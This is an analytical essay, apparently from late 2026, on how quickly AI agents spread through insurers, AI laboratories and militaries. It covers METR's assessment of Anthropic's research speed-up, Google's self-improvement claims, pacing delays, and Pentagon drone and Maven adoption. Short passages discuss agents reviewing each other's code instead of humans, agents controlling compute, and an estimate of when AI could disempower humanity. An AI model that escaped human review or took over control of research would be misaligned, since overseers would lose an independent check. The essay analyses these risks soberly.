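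There is little evidence so far of firms built around agents taking over ordinary industries. Anthropic sells agents, so its rapid growth mainly shows how quickly other companies are buying them. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that some of its engineers no longer write any code. He estimated that coding models sped up the company's work by 15% to 20% in early 2026, up from about 5% six months earlier, which is too little to explain revenue growing tenfold every year.

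The nearest example in insurance is Lemonade, an American company that sold its first policies in 2016 and automated much of its claims handling from the start. By early 2025 it had about $1 billion in annual premiums, roughly 0.1% of the American property and casualty market. It had nothing like today's agents for most of that time, so its growth is better evidence of how hard it is to enter insurance than of what agents can do. A company that started with 0.1% of the market and doubled its share every year would take eight years to reach a quarter of the market. It would also need a lot of capital, because American regulators look closely at insurers whose annual premiums exceed three times their capital.

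Software should be the easiest industry for newcomers to enter, since it takes little capital and no license. Patel asked Amodei why coding agents had not produced a "renaissance of software", with products that would not otherwise exist. Amodei agreed that finishing more code doesn't immediately produce larger gains, but expected the effect to come very fast.

Continual learning could even help large companies against new ones. If an agent stores what it learns in its weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behavior), each company may need its own version of the model. Running a separate version is efficient only if it handles thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates that the most efficient number for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, is more than 2,400, and that a person running a private version alone might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently. Continual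 learning would let agents join a firm like new employees, but it could also make them cheaper for a big insurer than for a small challenger. The difference would be smaller for a startup with fifty employees and thousands of busy agents, and for everyone if developers could store each company's knowledge in a small add-on to a shared model.

### Rewards large enough to justify the risk

Organizations may also become less careful. Amodei told Patel that many large companies had found Claude Code so productive that they were taking shortcuts in their usual procurement. He said they were moving much faster than when Anthropic offered only direct access to its models.

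Competition can make a risk worth taking even if the agent doesn't improve. Suppose an agent saves an insurer $40 per claim but wrongly refuses one claim in fifty, and each wrongful refusal costs $5,000 in compensation and legal fees. The errors cost an average of $100 per claim, more than the $40 saved, so the insurer should wait. Now suppose its rivals start paying claims in an afternoon, and the insurer loses $70 per claim in business by staying slow. Using the agent now saves $110 per claim, more than the errors cost, so the insurer should go ahead.

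Amodei gives a lot of weight to this kind of pull but doesn't assume that it overcomes everything. Amodei describes two fast exponentials, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. The spread will be faster than for any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast". If laboratories had what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one or two years, or at most five. Medicine could take longer. By Amodei's account, COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio many decades after the first vaccine.

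Anthropic benefits if people believe this, so its spending is better evidence of how confident Amodei is. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company has to order computing power before it knows how much customers will buy. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for that and revenue came to $800 billion instead, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, so the company bought less. Someone who was sure that customers would adopt agents immediately would have ordered more.

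The decision also shows why large rewards don't always lead organizations to take risks. Anthropic refused a bet that could have destroyed it, even though the potential reward was as large as any company has ever pursued. An insurer has similar reasons for caution if it could lose its license after one bad month with an agent. Many organizations, such as tax offices and peacetime armies, also face little competition.

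Competition can also spread the use of agents without producing much of value. AI as Normal Technology argues that in law and scientific research, competition turns productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use agents to write ten times as many pages, the lawyers have adopted AI quickly, but the court won't decide more cases and may decide fewer.

### Which arguments would defeat the opposing view

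If agents could join firms as new employees do, institutions would not determine how fast AI takes over most office work. Firms could put a better agent into an existing job without changing the job, so AI would take over the work sooner as agents improved. Work that requires a license or special authority would be an exception. Someone who rejects the idea of institutional delay could still expect many years of modest change, because agents this capable may be years away. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning by 2027 or 2028.

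If new firms displaced existing ones, the forecast of a slow transition would be wrong even if the reasons behind it were right. Every existing insurer could be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and still lose its customers to a faster one. This can happen only where new firms can enter and customers can leave, which rules out courts, armies and most government offices. It would also take most of a decade if the new firms started small, though a large company from another industry could do it faster.

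Agents that do their own integration would shorten the delay but not remove it, and the same is true of stronger competition. In the invented project, agents cut two years to thirteen months, and an insurer under competitive pressure might shorten the remaining negotiations by accepting more risk, but people would still have to make the decisions. The combined reduction could still be large. If a typical delay fell from twenty years to three, institutions would still set the pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but the transition would take much less time than they expect.

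## The view that AI laboratories will move fast while everyone else lags

The insurer in these examples buys its agents from a company that also uses them for its own work. On a third view of the transition, that company will integrate agents almost as soon as they are good enough, while most of its customers will take years. People who hold this view can accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about hospitals and courts and still expect AI's abilities to grow very fast, because agents would be speeding up the research that produces better agents.

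### Davidson's estimates from 2023

Tom Davidson gave the first full statement of this view in 2023, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His middle estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. Actual use of AI would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, assuming the AI did what its developers intended.

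Davidson had several reasons for the longer figure. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and organizations that AI was about to replace would try to block it. People would also hesitate to hand over nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that the AI was safe, and so would remain a bottleneck. But Davidson wasn't confident, partly because a very capable AI might persuade regulators to allow its use.

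Davidson thought these obstacles were much weaker inside AI research, because regulation would apply less and a laboratory that used its own agents would get better models sooner. Davidson therefore expected laboratories to use AI for research tasks soon after it could do them. AI would also be able to do a given share of tasks in AI research before it could do the same share in the rest of the economy. By the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be doing 20% to 40% of those in AI research, which would then run 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback shortened the capabilities takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

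| Time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them | Chance, for cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Chance, for AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The takeoff looks slower in the last column only because the clock starts earlier, when AI can do a fifth of the research.

Davidson called these numbers "not robust", and they depend heavily on how much computation is needed to train human-level AI. If training takes about 100,000 times less computation than Davidson's middle estimate, the chance of a takeoff within a year rises from 25% to 40%. The figures also date from a time when Davidson thought AI could not readily automate even 1% of tasks.

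### Why a laboratory can absorb agents quickly

An AI laboratory builds the agents it uses. If an agent keeps misreading the company's code, the laboratory's own staff can fix the agent, and they may have had the model for weeks before any customer gets it. An insurer with the same problem has to report it to its supplier and wait for the next version.

Most of an AI laboratory's work is digital, and computers can check much of it. According to the summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026), programming suited machine learning because a developer can run generated code and test whether it works. An insurer, by contrast, might learn about a wrongful refusal only when the customer complains. But according to the same talk, some decisions about a system's architecture have consequences that are still visible ten years later, and no quick test can settle those decisions.

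Few outsiders have to approve how an AI laboratory uses agents internally. Unlike an insurer automating its claims handling, a laboratory that lets an agent rewrite a data filter doesn't need an insurance regulator's consent, and no customer's claim depends on the result. Its staff also joined a company whose purpose is to automate work, so they are less likely than claims handlers to be surprised when their jobs change.

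The laboratory can also hand over work gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares this to an employee's career. A beginner might fix a broken export button, someone more experienced finds out why a network slows down, and the most senior people decide what to build next quarter. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Handing over each more senior kind of work requires more trust, and handing over the last would require senior researchers to give up the decisions their standing depends on.

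In adoption-capacity theory, coding agents need little organizational capital from a laboratory because they fit into existing teams. The laboratory also has plenty of this capital, since it spends much of its budget on experiments that could make its present methods obsolete. Their financial intensity is moderate. A laboratory can run its own models without paying the retail price, but a chip running an agent can't train a new model or serve a customer at the same time. Coding agents therefore belong close to the chat assistant, among the innovations that spread fast. Agents that chose and ran the research themselves would be closer to aircraft carriers, because they would need far more chips and would change who is in charge.

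### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google's AI research from agents, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Agents wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to review code changes before they were submitted. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

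Google's leaders sounded more excited. In the same month Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said researchers and models were building the next version together and that Google had started on the path to recursive self-improvement. *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also quotes Vihan Jain, who leads this work. Jain wrote that teams refining a model after its initial training had begun to ask for a quota of Argon's time instead of chips.

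On November 29, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) counts four releases between October 13 and November 18. By then, agents controlled part of the computing power Google used to develop its next models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

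These accounts could all be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so the pace may have changed. Self-improvement could also have been a major source of progress without speeding up progress overall, if older sources were running out. But four releases in five weeks may reflect how Google divided up its products more than how fast its research moved. The safety report's steady index is better evidence, and it suggests a laboratory can adopt agents for most of its coding without getting much faster.

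### OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, so that laboratories could use it to agree on safety measures (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

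Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the data. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that the models as a whole improved seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. The test text was also a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

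Even if the improvement is real, agents may not have caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had built up. Pachocki's forecast fits this explanation, since he wrote that AI might bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", after the acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured.

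### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best evidence that agents are speeding up a laboratory comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

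If AI did double the pace, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and that agents mainly speed up work on the algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

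Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Making discovery two to three times as fast with the same chips would then require labor to become four to nine times as productive. Because faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra roughly estimates that labor would have to become ten times as productive.

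Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are bad at estimating such gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

The timing also counts against the claim that agents caused the whole change. The faster period began in October 2025, but in early 2026 Amodei still estimated the speed-up from coding models at only 15% to 20%. If he was roughly right, something else must have caused most of the early acceleration.

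In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because of a training method that OpenAI's models had benefited from earlier. Each company's progress sped up once. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Cotra accepts that the acceleration may have begun for mixed reasons, but thinks AI is now probably the main reason it continues. The next year should help to separate these explanations. A new training method would make progress faster but fairly steady, whereas agents that kept getting more useful should make it keep accelerating.

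In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds the report persuasive and now expects full automation of AI research much sooner. Davidson also considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point, more likely than before, but far from inevitable. Davidson doesn't give new numbers of years to replace the 2023 estimates. METR's central figure is above the 1.3 to 1.8 times that Davidson once expected by the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, though METR's range includes those values.

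### What still slows a laboratory down

An agent can write code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the laboratory needs chips to run them. Fortune (2026) describes this constraint at Google, where several teams can test changes to the smaller Flash models in parallel because each test needs less computing power than one on the larger Pro models. On Cotra's assumptions, researchers who became ten times as productive would make discoveries only about three times as fast unless they also got more chips.

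Davidson thinks Anthropic's experience counts against the most extreme version of this limit, since the company's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster. A milder version could still hold. Computing power might cap progress at several times today's pace, and some better algorithms may work only in very large models, so nobody can find them with small experiments.

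Experiments also take time. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that a laboratory's largest training runs last three or four months. If each run depends on the result of the one before, a laboratory can complete only three or four a year. Agents could make the runs more efficient or learn more from small tests, but they would still have to wait for a run to finish to see its result.

Human review is another limit. At Google, reviewers could become the bottleneck if agents wrote ten times as much code. A laboratory could let agents review each other's work, but it would then lose an independent check on them. Kavukcuoglu has said that people will continue to oversee the process at Google. More code may not produce much more research anyway. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant argued that easier coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't necessarily help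 it find good ones more often.

Security matters more in an AI laboratory than in most firms, because an agent that can start training runs and read the whole codebase has access to what the company most wants to protect. In late November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

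### A deliberate two-week delay

Anthropic has also decided to wait before using its new models for some of its own research. Amodei called for slower progress in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei also proposed that the law require all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

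The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modeled what such waits would do if laboratories kept to them throughout the takeoff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results, with wide uncertainty around the longer wait in particular:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
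|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues while the company waits to start the run. A waiting period affects every new AI model, so its effects add up.

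The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain only 84 days, even if no progress occurred during them. Lifland's estimate is lower still, presumably because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

A 14-day wait can have an effect only where the normal absorption lag is very short. It would make little difference to an insurer that needs two years to let agents settle claims. The promise also changes little for Anthropic if the company usually takes more than two weeks to start using a new model in its research.

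### What slow uptake can tell outsiders

If laboratories absorb agents this quickly, slow uptake elsewhere is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. If agents become able to do another 10% of all tasks each year, organizations with a three-year lag have a deployment overhang of 30%, while a laboratory with a one-month lag has one of less than 1%. If AI research then speeds up and the yearly gain doubles, the laboratory's overhang stays below 2%, but the overhang elsewhere grows towards 60% over the next three years. During those years, the other organizations would still hand over tasks at the old rate, so a survey of their AI use would not show the speedup.

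Economic statistics that show little change therefore can't refute a claim that research inside AI laboratories has doubled in speed. They are still good evidence about the rest of the economy, and even if research at Anthropic is twice as fast, insurers won't necessarily reorganize any sooner.

Outsiders can learn more from the models that laboratories release. They can see the acceleration that nostalgebraist describes at Anthropic in public test scores, without access to internal models. But this works only if laboratories release their best models reasonably soon. Davidson warned in 2023 that a laboratory might prefer to use its best AI to improve the next one. He gave about a 15% chance that AI's economic impact, excluding its work in AI research, would still be below $3 trillion a year when some AI first became capable of disempowering humanity. By his estimate, $3 trillion corresponds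 to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that laboratories are in the best position to track how much AI speeds up their research, and that outside inference would be "far less reliable". They also acknowledge that a company might not want to be the only one publishing such figures, since this could help competitors or attract regulators. OpenAI took that risk with its loss data, and Anthropic's chief science officer followed on December 4 (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan cautions that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Outside tests may also become less useful, since METR's evaluators report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026,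 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Anthropic's waiting period could provide a more direct measurement of how long a laboratory takes to start using a new model. To keep its promise, the company has to know when each frontier model finished training and when researchers first used it to improve later models. If it published both dates, outsiders could calculate the delay, though they would still need to know how much work the laboratory then gives the model.

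## Whether war and competition shorten the delay

The three views of the AI transition first differ on how an organization responds when it can no longer safely wait. An organization in danger should reorganize quickly if strong enough pressure can overcome institutional delay, but danger should make less difference if the delay comes mostly from building things, training people and finding out what works. People who expect AI laboratories to race ahead while everyone else lags must also assume that the delay elsewhere would persist under considerable pressure.

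War puts more pressure on an organization than commercial rivalry does, because an army that adapts too slowly loses soldiers and territory. Armed forces have also used AI under several degrees of pressure, from peacetime rivalry to a fight for national survival, so we can compare these cases.

### Eight barriers in peace and in total war

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes eight barriers to the wide use of AI in the US armed forces, with autonomous drones as the main example. He also predicts how a total war against an equal opponent, such as China, would affect these barriers.

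| Barrier | Example from peacetime or a limited war | What total war would do |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Congress has stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone for over a decade | Remove most of it early |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one small drone | Speed it up greatly |
| Culture | Commanders prefer the aircraft on which they built their careers | Overcome it, after early resistance |
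| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew a year after its contract but needed six more years to be cleared for operations | Shorten it, down to a minimum of safety |
| Technology | Software that recognizes objects performs about 30% worse on a drone's small computer than in the laboratory | Bring money and talent, but leave the hardest problems |
| Industry | Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market | Raise output, but leave high wages and missing parts |
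| Integration | Units need new doctrine, training and supply lines | Leave it difficult, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq, and up to an hour in Afghanistan | Speed up some approvals, but leave commanders in charge |

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, draws on his service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. These sources give him details that official accounts tend to leave out, but they don't show how typical his cases are. He also doesn't estimate how many months each barrier adds, so we can't tell from his paper which matters most.

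The last column is a forecast based mainly on the Second World War and Ukraine, since the United States has not fought a total war for eighty years. Steckler himself says that drones are among the hardest uses of AI. They have to be manufactured, and they must work in smoke, rain and radio jamming with very little computing power. Software agents avoid many of these difficulties.

### A decade with the wrong drone

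In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The colonel who commanded the brigade said up to 95% of missions succeeded with the pairing, compared with 80% without it. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, a surveillance drone it already owned, as a stopgap while it retired an old scout helicopter.

The Shadow drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Helicopter crews already had too much to do, and a faulty link to the drone added to their work. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the project going until 2025 anyway, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing of drone and helicopter in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program.

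This looks like the narrow task focus that hinders adoption, according to adoption-capacity theory. The Army wanted drones to serve helicopter pilots and gave little thought to what drones might do without them. In 2016 the general in charge of its aviation center argued against buying more drones because "you get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

But the crews who left the Shadow behind had better drones available, so they were not resisting progress. Part of the delay in this case was the time the Army took to drop a bad idea. A survey of drone use in 2021 would have ranked Steckler's own squadron among the leaders, and the Army named it the top aviation battalion that year, partly for persisting with the project.

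Pressure can shorten a delay only if it reaches the people who can end it. Combat changed what the crews did years before it changed the program, because the crews had no good way to report the problem and the Army promoted officers who reported success.

### Two attempts to get cheap drones quickly

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small drones that explode on their target and cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

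Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The program had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and usual contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition. American factories also could not make drones in large numbers.

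The Pentagon had good reason to hurry in 2023. It was competing with China, and it could see in Ukraine what cheap drones could do. But the managers of Replicator, its drone program, still had to work through the existing system. The program also came with no new doctrine, so the units that received drones got no guidance on how to use them.

The LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, went much better. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. In the summer of 2025 the company won a $30 million contract through a program the Pentagon had set up in 2022 for quick purchases. Less than a year later, American forces were flying the drone in combat against Iran. The war began in February 2026, so it can't explain the fast start.

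The LUCAS was easier to field than the drones in Replicator. Its designers copied the Iranian Shahed, which had already proved effective in Ukraine and the Middle East. It probably also fitted into existing plans for air strikes, much as a cheap missile would. And nobody has shown that SpektreWorks could make drones by the thousand, as Replicator required. Still, the case shows that the Pentagon can buy and use a new weapon within a year when a small company has a finished idea and few offices are involved.

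### What Ukraine could and could not speed up

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. Comparing an average with a best case overstates the change a little, but the drop is still very large. Ukraine can accept the extra risk because the drones are cheap. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, they simply stop using it.

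Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes the rest of the Ukrainian system. Charities raise money for particular needs at the front within days. A government program called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks, and developers work close to the units and send them software updates under fire. Western defense programs typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Ruzic thinks other armies could copy some of this, such as placing engineers with units. He doubts they could copy the whole system in peacetime, because people tolerate its risks only when their country's existence is at stake.

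Ukrainian leaders' attitudes changed too. At first they looked down on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, because the drones seemed low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage, and demand from the front overcame the leaders' doubts.

Yet even with much of the institutional delay gone, Ukraine still depends on human pilots. It trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025 and wants more. Soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. AI has helped with parts of the job. A Ukrainian company sells a $300 guidance module, and such modules can keep a drone flying toward a target after the radio link fails. According to Steckler, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to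 70–80%. But every system still needed at least one person to operate it.

Ukraine has strong reasons to replace its drone pilots if it can, since each one takes months to train and may be killed. Its approval process would barely slow this down. So technical capability is probably the main limit on fully autonomous drones there, though institutions may have been the limit on drones in general before 2022. In the US armed forces both limits apply, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

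Wartime pressure shortened the delay less for complicated equipment. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighter jets to Ukraine, and top Ukrainian pilots started training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently. Ukraine's allies decided when to deliver the jets, but pilots and mechanics would have needed much of that time to train anyway.

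The United States could not easily match Ukraine's output either. A Ukrainian factory worker earns roughly $500 to $700 a month, about a tenth of the American wage, and Ukrainian manufacturers can use cheap Chinese parts that American weapons makers must avoid. But low wages don't explain why testing became so much faster, because Ukrainian wages were also low before 2022.

Smaller wars have changed the US military more slowly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. Troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and hundreds of people died because the vehicles arrived several years late. These wars did not threaten the survival of the United States, so the military kept much of its peacetime system.

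Danger can even lengthen a delay. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A crew under missile attack has good reason to stay with software it knows, so it needs to learn to trust a new version before the fighting starts.

### Software that spread without a war

GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models for office work. It opened in December 2025, before the war with Iran. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched it 54 days after being ordered to. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, presents GenAI.mil as proof that government can adopt technology early. He works for Google Public Sector, which helped build the platform.

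About 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI at the start of 2025, mostly through homemade tools. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September an official still gave the total as 1.7 million, out of 3 million personnel (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*), which suggests growth had nearly stopped. However, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) gives a higher figure from the same month, and the two figures conflict unless they count different things.

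About 500,000 people, or one in six, use the platform nearly every day. By April they had created 100,000 agents on it, though this count doesn't show how many do useful work. One known use is writing reports to Congress.

Even this easy kind of adoption can be delayed. Google released one of its models to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day in May 2026. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The difference may be that Google already had a working connection to the Pentagon's systems. If so, much of the delay occurs only once for each supplier, and better models from the same supplier can follow quickly.

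The Pentagon is only beginning to reorganize around these tools. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force that has been reworking procedures in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. By September, more than half of the Pentagon's staff had used the platform. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that month that the department was now looking at how to fit agents into its work, and he worried about a shortage of computing power.

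GenAI.mil therefore shows that a large bureaucracy can give its staff access to AI within two months and have it widely used within a year, without a war. The rollout needed determined leaders, a finished commercial product, and a use that left everyone's job in place.

### Whether faster targeting is absorption

Project Maven, the drone-video program that Horowitz expected to be easy to adopt, began in 2017 and later expanded into targeting and strikes. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system's AI models mark possible targets in drone and satellite images. An officer can select a target, compare the available aircraft by distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program.

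Politics slowed Project Maven in its early years. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2022 an official blamed Congress for holding up a planned transfer of the project (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The deputy defense secretary did not order that the Maven Smart System become a permanent program until March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began. The timing may be a coincidence, since the order cited a long-term plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.

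The war doesn't seem to have sped up Maven's spread. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), which means the number doubled about every seven months. Palantir claimed in 2026 that the number had been doubling every six months for more than two years, so the fast growth began well before the war. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

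According to the best-known claim about Maven, the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, image-recognition AI raised this to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the project, made this claim anonymously for a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and nobody has published the measurements.

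Processing a target is also different from striking one. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in less than three days. Something else must have limited the rate of strikes after the first day, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs, the time people took to approve strikes, or a shortage of targets worth hitting. A better model would not have helped much with any of these, except possibly the approvals.

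There is good evidence that the work inside targeting staffs has changed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. Stanley says the same work used to require eight or nine separate computer systems, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives a similar range. According to Maven's first director, analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If staffs in real wars have shrunk by anything like as much as in the exercises, people's roles and training must have changed, which is absorption. But an exercise is simpler than a war, and there are no published figures on the size of the staffs that chose targets in Iran.

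Steckler nevertheless thinks Maven has not fundamentally changed how America fights. The United States bombed Iran as it has bombed other countries for decades, but drew up its target lists faster. He adds that this didn't bring strategic success and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress.

Both judgements can be correct, because they describe organizations of different sizes. The targeting cell seems to have absorbed AI, while the armed forces around it have mostly kept their old methods. An insurer could be in the same position if agents assessed every claim within minutes but the accounts office still paid once a week. The Pentagon's wider plan to link sensors and weapons is at a much earlier stage. In April 2025, government auditors found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the work and a way to track progress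 toward concrete goals.

Maven also shows that political disputes can persist in wartime. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The military therefore had to plan to replace the model that had reportedly made targeting five times as fast. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting another model to classified networks would take a lot of work. Steckler's prediction is about total war, so this dispute during a limited war doesn't refute it.

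### What haste costs

During the war, an airstrike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to Steckler. The strike was under formal investigation when his paper came out in August 2026, and the paper doesn't attribute it to AI or haste.

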